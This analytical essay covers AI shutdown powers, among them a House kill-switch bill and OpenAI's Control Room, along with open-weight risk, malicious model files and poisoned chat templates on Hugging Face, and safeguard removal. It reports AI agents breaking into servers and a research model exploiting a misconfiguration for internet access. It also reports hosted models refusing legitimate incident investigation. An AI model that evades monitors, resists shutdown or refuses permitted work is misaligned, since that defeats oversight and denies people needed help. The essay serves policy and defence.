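The Commerce Department had to adapt export controls written for other problems, but a bill in Congress would create a power specifically for stopping AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill was still in committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends.

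The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial services are exempt.

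Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, shut the system down, end all access, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. The department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model or disabling one ability, and the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

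The department could order a company to act once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. This means one of the following, outside red-teaming or other structured testing:

- The system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
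- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The developer or operator loses control, for example because the system pursues a goal of its own or obtains its own weights without permission.

The company would have to report such an incident within 15 days of learning about it. After an order, it would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

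A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The $20 million is about two weeks' income from the system for a company that only just met the revenue test, but less than four hours' income for one earning $50 billion a year. For the larger company, the threat of a court order might matter more than the fine.

The bill probably would not have authorised the June suspension. No one had reported deaths or large losses, and Fable 5 was doing what its users asked. The model also had no revenue from the previous year to count towards the revenue test, because it had launched only three days earlier. The bill would have covered it only if the department had treated it as part of an older system or used its rulemaking power to change the definition.

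The Hugging Face break-in may also fall outside the bill, which covers only systems offered to others. Broadband Breakfast notes that the break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Agents attacking another company's servers are arguably no longer in a controlled test, but the model was still unreleased.

The bill does not cover a company that publishes a model's weights without running a service, however capable the model is. If the company also hosts the model and meets the revenue test, it must be able to stop its own service, but it need not be able to stop other people's copies. The bill mentions how a developer makes weights available only as a factor for the department to consider when it updates the definitions.

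### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI has built a way to stop the unreleased models that the bill does not cover. *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks the jobs in which OpenAI's researchers train, test and use models. The system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room stops a training job. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time, much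 as a Mac stores the result of a check on a developer's certificate. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, frontier research jobs get no output until it works again. OpenAI can accept this because an unnecessary stop mainly delays its own researchers. The same rule in a public service would cut off every customer whenever the checking system failed. OpenAI says its public service has a more centralised design and already has procedures for taking models down.

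The 35 seconds start when a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job, so they do not include the time taken to detect the problem. Stopping the model's output also does not undo what an agent has already done. If the agent has started an ordinary program on another computer, that program can keep running without the model.

A fast stop also gives the company time to investigate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI says it has since closed the gap.

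### What sudden withdrawal costs users

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but few can have come to depend on it in three days, and they could go back to Anthropic's older models. Withdrawing a model that businesses had used for a year would do much more harm. A replacement gives different answers to the same instructions, so a company that has built a product on one model has to retest it with the new one. A hospital or bank might need to finish those tests before it could safely resume work.

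The June order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders the model was meant to help. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos customers already had permission to use the stronger abilities. The first customers to regain access waited two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones. Anthropic had expected competitors to match its models within six to twelve months, so two weeks was roughly 4% to 8% of the defenders' head start. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the order did not cover the earlier Mythos Preview.

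Other companies now have to plan for similar orders. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls could make the next suspension narrower, but companies would have to collect more personal information from people who have done nothing wrong.

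Frequent withdrawals could also weaken control over AI in the long run. A business that cannot tolerate an interruption may choose an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, where neither the developer nor a government can switch it off remotely.

### When someone has stolen the weights

Withdrawal works only while nobody but the operator has a usable copy of the weights. A thief can run a stolen copy on other hardware without the original filters, and cutting off every legitimate account does not stop it. The thief would need expensive equipment, since a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per weight. That would stop most individuals but not a government or a large company.

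A developer's best chance to intervene is before the whole file has left its servers. At one gigabit per second, copying a terabyte takes a little over two hours. Limiting the outgoing connection to a hundredth of that speed extends the copy to more than nine days, which gives the developer's security staff much longer to notice. A system such as Control Room would not help by itself, because refusing requests for model output does not stop someone from copying a file.

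Shutting down the public service after a theft could make matters worse. The thief would still have the model, while defenders would lose a tool for finding the flaws the thief was trying to exploit. Unless the service itself was causing harm, the developer would probably do better to keep it running for defenders.

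## What model-sharing platforms screen and remove

Developers of open-weight models deliberately give up control of the weights, usually by uploading them to a model-sharing platform. Hugging Face, the best-known platform, has some of the same tools as an app store but uses them much more lightly.

### From upload to download

Anyone with an account can publish a model on Hugging Face. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026), the platform gives some organisations a verified badge, which confirms who they are but not that their models are safe. Publishers can sign their uploads but don't have to. Apple, by contrast, checks every developer's identity before accepting their first app.

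Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time the owner adds or changes something, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. It also looks for passwords the owner left in the files by mistake. It shows the results of outside scanners next to each file, including scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog and, since October 2025, VirusTotal (2025). Apple reviews an app before anyone can download it, whereas Hugging Face scans a model after the upload. The scan can take a few minutes, so a file with no label may not have finished scanning.

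If a scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the owner to delete it, whereas Apple would keep an app with the same problem out of its store.

Owners can also make users request access, which means logging in, accepting a licence and sharing contact details before downloading. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, point out that the platforms did not verify those details, so the requirement could be closer to "friction theatre" than to real protection. Meta used a stricter version for its Llama 2 models, giving Hugging Face a list of approved email addresses. In either case the owner decides who gets the model, whereas an app store sets most of the rules itself.

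Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face, which opens a public discussion on the model's page, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The company can then disable the model or suspend the account. Owners who disagree can write to the company's legal department, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of the rules. Existing copies of a disabled model keep working, as do those of an app removed from a store.

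Other platforms seem to do less. Siddiq and colleagues compared five platforms as of October 2025 and found documented malware scanning only at Hugging Face. OpenMMLab was the closest to an app store because its maintainers review every contribution, but it had only 16 model repositories (folders that hold a model's files). *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found no documented security measures at two more platforms, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub. A platform may scan files without documenting it.

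### Files that run code when opened

Although model weights are only numbers, whether a model is as safe to open as a photograph depends on its file format.

Many model files use pickle, the Python programming language's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved. One instruction can fetch a function, meaning a named piece of code on the user's computer, and another can run it with inputs from the file. Legitimate files use these instructions to rebuild the model's data structures, but an attacker can use them to fetch the function that passes commands to the operating system and give it a command that steals passwords. The command runs while the model is loading, before the user has given the model any input. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a harmless file that prints a taunt and then loads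 normally, so an attack that printed nothing could go unnoticed.

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to remove this danger. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, precision, dimensions and position of each block of weights. The rest is raw numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. The format has no instruction for fetching or running a function, so an attacker cannot insert a command that the loader would run.

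Pickle has remained common anyway. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that among models with at least 1,000 downloads a month, 44.9% of repositories still contained pickle files in March 2025. About 21% offered only pickle files, and those repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month. Developers of leading language models mostly publish in safer formats, but people who fine-tune the models sometimes add a pickle file of training settings.

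A safe weights file also doesn't protect users from separate programs that come with the model. Some models have designs too new for the standard software, so their publishers include Python code to run them. Users must turn on an option called "trust_remote_code", and the code then runs with the same access as any other program they start. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7%. None of the five platforms provided a full sandbox for this code.

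### How often scanners are wrong

Kellas and colleagues tested four defences on 84 malicious pickle models, some real and some made for research, and 252 harmless ones:

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | loads the model and watches for certain dangerous actions | 40 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
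| PyTorch's restricted loader | allows only functions on a fixed safe list | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| PickleBall | allows only functions that the model's own software needs | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 |

ModelScan, one of the scanners whose results Hugging Face displays, missed nine harmful models. Five used dangerous functions that were not on its list, and three fetched their harmful part only while loading. The two loaders, PyTorch's and PickleBall, work more like an iPhone, which blocks any software it does not recognise. They stopped every attack but also blocked many harmless models, and some software makers have turned PyTorch's loader off so that their models will load. The researchers who tested PickleBall also designed it, and 84 attacks are too few to show that it would stop every new one.

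Because malicious models are rare, most warnings will be false alarms, as with the classifiers on Fable 5. If a platform had 100,000 harmless pickle models and ten malicious ones, more than 99.8% of ModelScan's warnings would be wrong at the error rates in this test. Users who see that many false alarms will probably learn to ignore the warnings. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* acknowledges that some models marked "Dangerous" are harmless and that some malicious ones have no mark.

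Many developers seem to ignore the warnings. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe. They found 3,757 of them, or 22%, in at least one open-source project. They found no check of where the model had come from in the recurring patterns of code that loaded these models. One flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, appeared in 449 projects. A listing does not prove that a model is malicious, so the study is better evidence that developers disregard warnings than that attackers have reached thousands of projects.

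Attackers can also avoid the files that scanners examine most closely. Siddiq and colleagues ran several of Hugging Face's scanners on the custom code that loads with models. The scanners reported nothing, because they mainly inspect weights files. General code checkers reported too much, and one flagged thousands of repositories, mostly for minor style issues.

On 24 November 2026, JFrog found an attack that used custom code. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had published a fake language model whose code stole passwords. The agent tested it on its own machine and accidentally published its keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded a version with no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The platform disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

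Some attackers use the platform only to advertise. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that criminals used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (small web apps hosted on the site) and 1,559 GitHub repositories to promote fake computer game cheats. One of the installers contained a program that steals data from Windows computers.

### A clean file can hold a harmful model

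A malware scan checks a model file for malicious code, so a safetensors file can pass every scan and still contain a model that will help plan a cyberattack or give false medical advice. Detecting this requires running the model and testing it, which none of Hugging Face's documented upload scans does.

An attack from late November 2026 shows how the two problems can overlap. It used GGUF, a format for quantised models which, unlike pickle, has no known way of running code. The security project malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads between them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that the attackers altered the chat template, a short script in the file that formats each prompt. In two models, they hid a Windows program after the weights, in a part of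 the file that loading software does not read, and changed the template so that every reply began with a command to unpack and run the program. The other three instructed coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user's message included "What is".

These models write a command, and the harm begins if a person or an agent runs it. Loading the models does not run the attackers' program. All five were still online when malspark published its findings on 27 November. Hugging Face then disabled them, but a copy of one remained on another platform, Ollama, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). JFrog had found a different group of malicious models on Hugging Face that same week, so the total was higher than five.

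A far larger group of models lacks safeguards but contains no hidden program. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the platform had more than 6,500 models in July with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Abliterating a model means finding the pattern in its activations associated with refusal and altering the weights to suppress it. Hugging Face removed one model that its publisher had marketed for cyberattacks, but many of the others remain. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's policy restricts material designed to damage or break into computer systems. A general-purpose model that no longer refuses requests does not clearly fit that description. It can help criminals, but it can also help defenders whose questions other models refuse, as happened to Hugging Face itself in July.

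### What three platforms took down

Model-sharing platforms have had to decide what to screen and remove for years, and Gorwa and Veale studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai handled these decisions up to late 2023.

In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned a language model on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" forum, which is notorious for racism. He let the model post more than 30,000 messages there and then published it on Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. The company had no content policy that covered it. Its chief executive first suggested keeping the model online but adding more disclaimers and removing the browser demo. Staff eventually blocked access completely because they could find no licence or access rule that would limit the model to research. Hugging Face then wrote a fuller policy.

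In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that could imitate the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader, saying that the underlying software's licence forbade political use. Gorwa and Veale object that such a model would count as legitimate satire in many countries. The case also shows a weakness in relying on licences. Publishers can put almost any condition in them, so a platform that promises to enforce them all ends up enforcing rules it did not choose.

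GitHub has had similar disputes over ordinary software. In 2020 it removed youtube-dl, a tool for downloading videos, after the US recording industry complained that it broke copyright protections. GitHub restored the tool following protests and legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against such complaints. In 2021 it removed code demonstrating an attack on Microsoft's email server, which hackers were already exploiting. Security researchers objected that they routinely publish such code once a fix exists. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, then adopted a narrower rule aimed at people who use its servers to deliver malware during an attack. GitHub (2021) says it generally takes the least restrictive action that deals with the problem, such as removing one project instead of closing an account.

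In 2019, GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, under its ban on sexually obscene content. It kept a general face-swapping program that people could also use for abuse, and for a time only required users to log in to access it. Gorwa and Veale still found copies of DeepNude on the site in 2023.

Civitai specialises in models that generate images and at first had almost no moderation. In 2023 it banned sexual images of real people but still allowed models trained to reproduce a celebrity's face. Users could combine one of these with a pornographic model and make the banned images on their own computers. Human reviewers checked images made with a model of a real person only if the uploader had labelled the model as depicting one, and someone planning abuse had no reason to add that label.

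In May 2025, after losing its card-payment provider, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, citing payment companies and new laws. In July it blocked visitors from the United Kingdom instead of trying to comply with the country's Online Safety Act. The news site 404 Media reported that month that users had moved more than 5,000 models of real people from Civitai to Hugging Face. The ban made such models harder to find on Civitai, which specialised in them, but many were now available on Hugging Face.

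### Content and tool at once

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are especially hard to moderate because they are both content and tools. A model is partly content because it can reproduce material from its training. Researchers found that GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. If a simple prompt can extract an illegal image or text from a model, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of that material. But a model is also a tool that can do thousands of things nobody has yet asked of it, most of them harmless.

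A moderator can judge a model by what its publisher intended, by what people have done with it or by what it could do. Intentions are the easiest to check because they are often clear from the title and description, but a dishonest publisher can write an innocent description. The platform has to follow events far outside its own site to learn what people have done with a model. Finding out what models could do would require testing millions of them, and AI companies take weeks to do this kind of testing. Judging by intention would explain why Hugging Face removed the model marketed for cyberattacks and left others that might be just as useful to an attacker.

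Most apps are easier to review than general language models because reviewers can judge an app against a narrow stated purpose, while a general model's stated purpose is to answer almost anything.

### Add-ons for AI agents

App-style review is better suited to add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. A common type, called a skill, is a folder of written instructions, often with small programs, for a task such as managing a calendar. A reviewer can read the skill and reject it if it does not match its description. The computer can also run the skill's programs in a sandbox.

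OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Its skill registry, ClawHub, had no such review, and anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. In February 2026 the security company Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious. It linked 335 of these to one campaign, whose skills posed as useful tools and told users to install another program first. On Macs, that program was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency.

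OpenClaw's developers then let users report skills, and automatically hid any skill that received enough reports. They also had VirusTotal scan every skill, block those it judged malicious and repeat the scan daily. Even a brief human review would probably have caught most of the campaign, because the instruction to install an unknown program was in plain text. But more careful attackers could keep the harmful part on a server until after the review, as the makers of MacSync Stealer did with their notarised Mac app.

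Skills also pose a problem that apps do not. A sandbox can confine a skill's programs, but the agent follows the skill's written instructions using whatever access it already has. If the user has connected the agent to their email, a calendar skill could include an instruction to forward private messages. Reviewers therefore have to read the instructions as carefully as the code.

### Making hosts answer for Chinese models

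In 2026 US officials considered making platforms responsible for where a model comes from, not just for malware or illegal content. The immediate cause was Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 27 July. By independent measures, it was within one generation of the leading American models.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes reports that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It was also considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before exporting controlled technology to a listed company. The listing would mainly restrict what Americans supply to Moonshot, not what they download from it. Liability for hosts would affect downloads directly, because it would give Hugging Face, an American company, a strong reason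 to remove the models.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Some have a direct interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and has announced that it is buying Hugging Face, and Microsoft owns GitHub. Their concern about hosts is still reasonable. A platform that can be penalised for keeping a model, but not for wrongly removing one, will remove too many, just as GitHub at first wrongly removed youtube-dl.

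Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has passed so far concerns the government's own purchases and systems. The main US sanctions law is a likely obstacle because it does not let the president block imports of "informational materials". Judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped a ban on TikTok in 2020. Nobody has yet tested in court whether the exception covers model weights.

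Hosts would also have trouble deciding which models to remove, because developers around the world fine-tune, quantise and merge Chinese models and publish the results under new names. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the Senate's version of this year's defence bill would forbid the Defense Department to use models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, or models substantially derived from them, even by distillation. Comparing weights could identify many fine-tuned copies but not distilled models.

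Zhou reports that by 15 October the government had not put the Chinese model companies on the Entity List over distillation, and the United States had no broad commercial ban on their models. The active proposals concerned government purchases. Besides the defence bill, two members of the House had introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, with exceptions such as security research. Neither bill would directly require Hugging Face to remove anything, but either could give American software companies that sell to the government a reason to stop using Chinese models. Congress had still not passed the defence bill in early December.

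## Why downloaded weights cannot be recalled, and what can be done instead

Even if Hugging Face removed every Chinese model, people who had already downloaded one could keep using it. Published weights meet none of the requirements for revocation. Modified copies have new hashes, programs such as llama.cpp load a file without contacting a server, and the person who wants to run a banned model usually controls the machine that would have to block it.

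### How copies spread

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent, a system in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another's computers. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies or download tools, but BitTorrent has no central server from which a company can have a file deleted.

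Modified versions soon followed. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published the first version of llama.cpp, which ran a quantised LLaMA on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a copy of the smallest LLaMA fine-tuned for less than $600. They soon took the public demo offline, but had already published the training data and code, so others could make their own versions. LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and the leak led to no known disaster. Although the leak doesn't show how much harm follows, it is evidence of how quickly a developer can lose control of a model.

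Newer models are copied in the same way. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in late August 2026, has 753 billion weights, too many for almost any home computer. Its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, nevertheless showed 410,074 downloads in a month and listed 37 quantised versions and three fine-tuned ones. Some of those downloads were probably automatic or repeated, so nobody knows how many separate copies exist.

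Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. The company could undo its sycophantic update to GPT-4o because it hosted the model. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

### What a late discovery costs

Suppose a model has a flaw that leads to one harmful incident a day, and someone discovers it on day 3. If the model is hosted, the developer withdraws it that day, after about three incidents. If the weights are public, the incidents continue until defences are in place. If that takes until day 300, there will have been about 300 incidents, 100 times as many.

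The developer therefore needs much stronger evidence before publishing weights than before hosting the model. Suppose the benefits of release justify an expected 0.3 incidents. The developer could then host the model despite a 10% chance that it has this flaw, since 10% of 3 is 0.3, but could publish the weights only if the chance were 0.1% or less. Under the 3/*n* rule, a bound 100 times lower also requires 100 times as many clean tests, a million instead of 10,000.

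The factor of 100 depends on the invented dates. If improving defences reduced the daily rate in a straight line to zero by day 300, the total would be about 150. But nobody monitors all the downloaded copies, so people might discover the flaw much later than day 3.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues, without giving a number, that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. It also points out that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone, including unskilled users. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai. Its support for stricter thresholds is notable because Z.ai has a commercial interest in publishing weights.

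### When similar models are already available

Publishing the model adds fewer incidents if attackers already have a comparable one. If they could cause 0.9 incidents a day with another open model, publishing the new one would add only 0.1 a day, or 30 over 300 days. If the existing model were just as useful to them, publication would add none.

Withdrawing a hosted model would also achieve little if comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the June order against Anthropic was hard to sustain for this reason. R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability at all, or only determines who can use it easily and who has to find another route. Making access harder still has some value, since casual criminals may give up.

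Developers have justified publishing weights by comparing their models with existing open models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's leading hosted model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably. The American company Thinking Machines applied the same standard to its Inkling models in 2026 and concluded in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

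How large an advance an open model appears to be depends on which models its developer compares it with. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, slightly ahead of the hosted models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 trailed both of them but beat every other model Z.ai tested, and more than doubled the score of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 was a large advance over other open models, though it looks like no great advance over the best hosted ones. The comparison with open models is more relevant to misuse, because criminals must get past filters and monitoring to misuse a hosted model but not a downloaded one.

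The comparison also needs a fixed starting date, so that small increases don't add up unnoticed. If ten successive releases each raised the incident rate by 10%, the final rate would be 2.6 times the original.

### The case for open weights

One reason to want downloaded weights is that the supplier can't recall them. When Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 in June, businesses running their own models were unaffected. In July, after hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack on its servers, it was able to investigate by running GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, less than a month before the attack. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* says that a local model also keeps working when the cloud or the connection to it fails.

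Local models also protect privacy. A hospital, for example, can analyse patients' records without sending them to another company.

Open weights also increase competition. The industry letter against broad restrictions on open models, signed by Microsoft (2026) and others, argues that they do so in chips, cloud services and applications as well as among model developers, which lowers costs. Customers can also adapt the models themselves. Tse and colleagues give the example of languages with few speakers, which a hosted model's developer may have little commercial reason to support.

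Outside researchers can learn things from a model's weights that they could not learn by prompting it. Thinking Machines credits open weights with much of what researchers know about the weakness of refusal training, including the discovery behind abliteration. Attackers benefited from that discovery too, but developers would be worse off if only attackers knew of it.

Some of these benefits do not require publishing the weights. Vetted researchers can provide much of the scrutiny if the developer gives them full access on its own servers. But customers are not independent of a developer that can cancel their access. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* accepts the argument about competition and calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers are still responsible for reducing foreseeable risks. That position seems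 right, since the benefits justify publishing a model only after it has passed careful testing.

### Publishing in stages

A developer can look for problems while it still controls the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. Staged release is the most practical alternative. The developer first hosts the model for a small group, then for the public with monitoring, and publishes the weights only if the results are reassuring.

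Thinking Machines suggests an extra stage in which customers fine-tune a model with their own data on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for abuse and cancel their access. The company says it has not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

Z.ai tried a short version of this with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after it published the weights.

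Two weeks with a small group will reveal only some problems. In the invented example, full public use causes one incident a day. If the hosted stage involves a hundredth as much use, the expected rate is one incident per 100 days, and the chance of seeing none in 14 days is 0.99¹⁴, or about 87%. Vetted partners are also less likely than criminals to misuse the model, so the chance of missing the flaw would be higher. A short stage is better at giving defenders a head start than at revealing problems, though many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a security update.

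GLM-5.3 showed another weakness of staged release. Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, and all of the improvement came from further training. Holding back GLM-5.3 therefore delayed most people, but not necessarily groups with the skill and computing power to try similar training on GLM-5.2.

Developers could also keep part of a model on their own servers and publish the rest, so that the model works only while the two parts are connected. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and that researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer must withhold to prevent this. Exchanging data between the parts also slows the model down. Encrypted computation could let people run a model without seeing its weights, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions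 of weights, which are thousands of times smaller than frontier models.

### Removing dangerous material before training

A model can't reveal facts it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons.

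Their filter worked in two steps. The first searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", that suggested suspicious content, and let through documents with fewer than two matches. The second used a small language model to select which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the second step and removed every document the term search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.

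The filtered models did poorly on questions about dual-use biology but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models substantially resisted this training, withstanding more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

That result is impressive for a safeguard, but it does not make an attack expensive. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the longest attack needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would finish in about three and a half hours. Casper and colleagues note that such attacks may cost only tens of dollars. Collecting 300 million tokens of suitable text may be harder for an attacker than the training, though it's unclear how hard that is.

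An attacker can also put the missing information into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could use dangerous material supplied this way, as a search tool might supply it. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, reduced this risk by training the model so that harmful subjects scramble its internal activations. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

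Larger models may behave differently. Casper and colleagues note that a version of training-data filtering used on gpt-oss had little effect, and that nobody knows whether models that learn more from each document need stricter filters. In their reading of the evidence, filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science, and does little to make a model less toxic or to make it refuse harmful requests.

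Filtering training data is particularly poorly suited to cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments, and its skill increased faster than the company expected. Removing documents from the original training data would probably not have prevented that. Filtering is more promising for biology because, as Thinking Machines argues, much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model can't easily deduce.

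### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Developers would prefer to add safeguards to a finished model, since training a new one on filtered data is expensive. Researchers have tried to train models so that later fine-tuning cannot easily restore a dangerous ability. One method simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to resist it. Others are meant to make the model "unlearn" a subject.

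The results so far are weak. Casper and colleagues write that designers often report that their defences resist thousands of examples, but that even the best fail after several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples restored supposedly unlearned knowledge, which suggests the method had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

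Casper and colleagues do not expect any safeguard to survive unlimited fine-tuning. They think the realistic aim is to make safeguards difficult enough to remove that people are deterred from trying. Filtering does this better than safeguards added later, but neither is close to replacing recall yet.

Developers should therefore test an open-weight model on the assumption that someone will remove its safeguards. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines has since tested Inkling this way, by training versions of it to comply with harmful requests and measuring what they could do. OpenAI's test went further, because OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become better at dangerous tasks.

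### What remains controllable after publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that governments can still use export controls at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) is more sceptical of export controls and focuses on the companies that provide access to models. Both approaches depend on most people not running the largest models on their own equipment.

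At two bytes per weight, GLM-5.3 would take up about 1.5 terabytes. Cornelißen (2026) says in *GLM-5.3* that running it takes at least 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. Most users therefore rely on a hosting company, which can check its customers, filter requests and stop serving the model, as Anthropic can with its own models.

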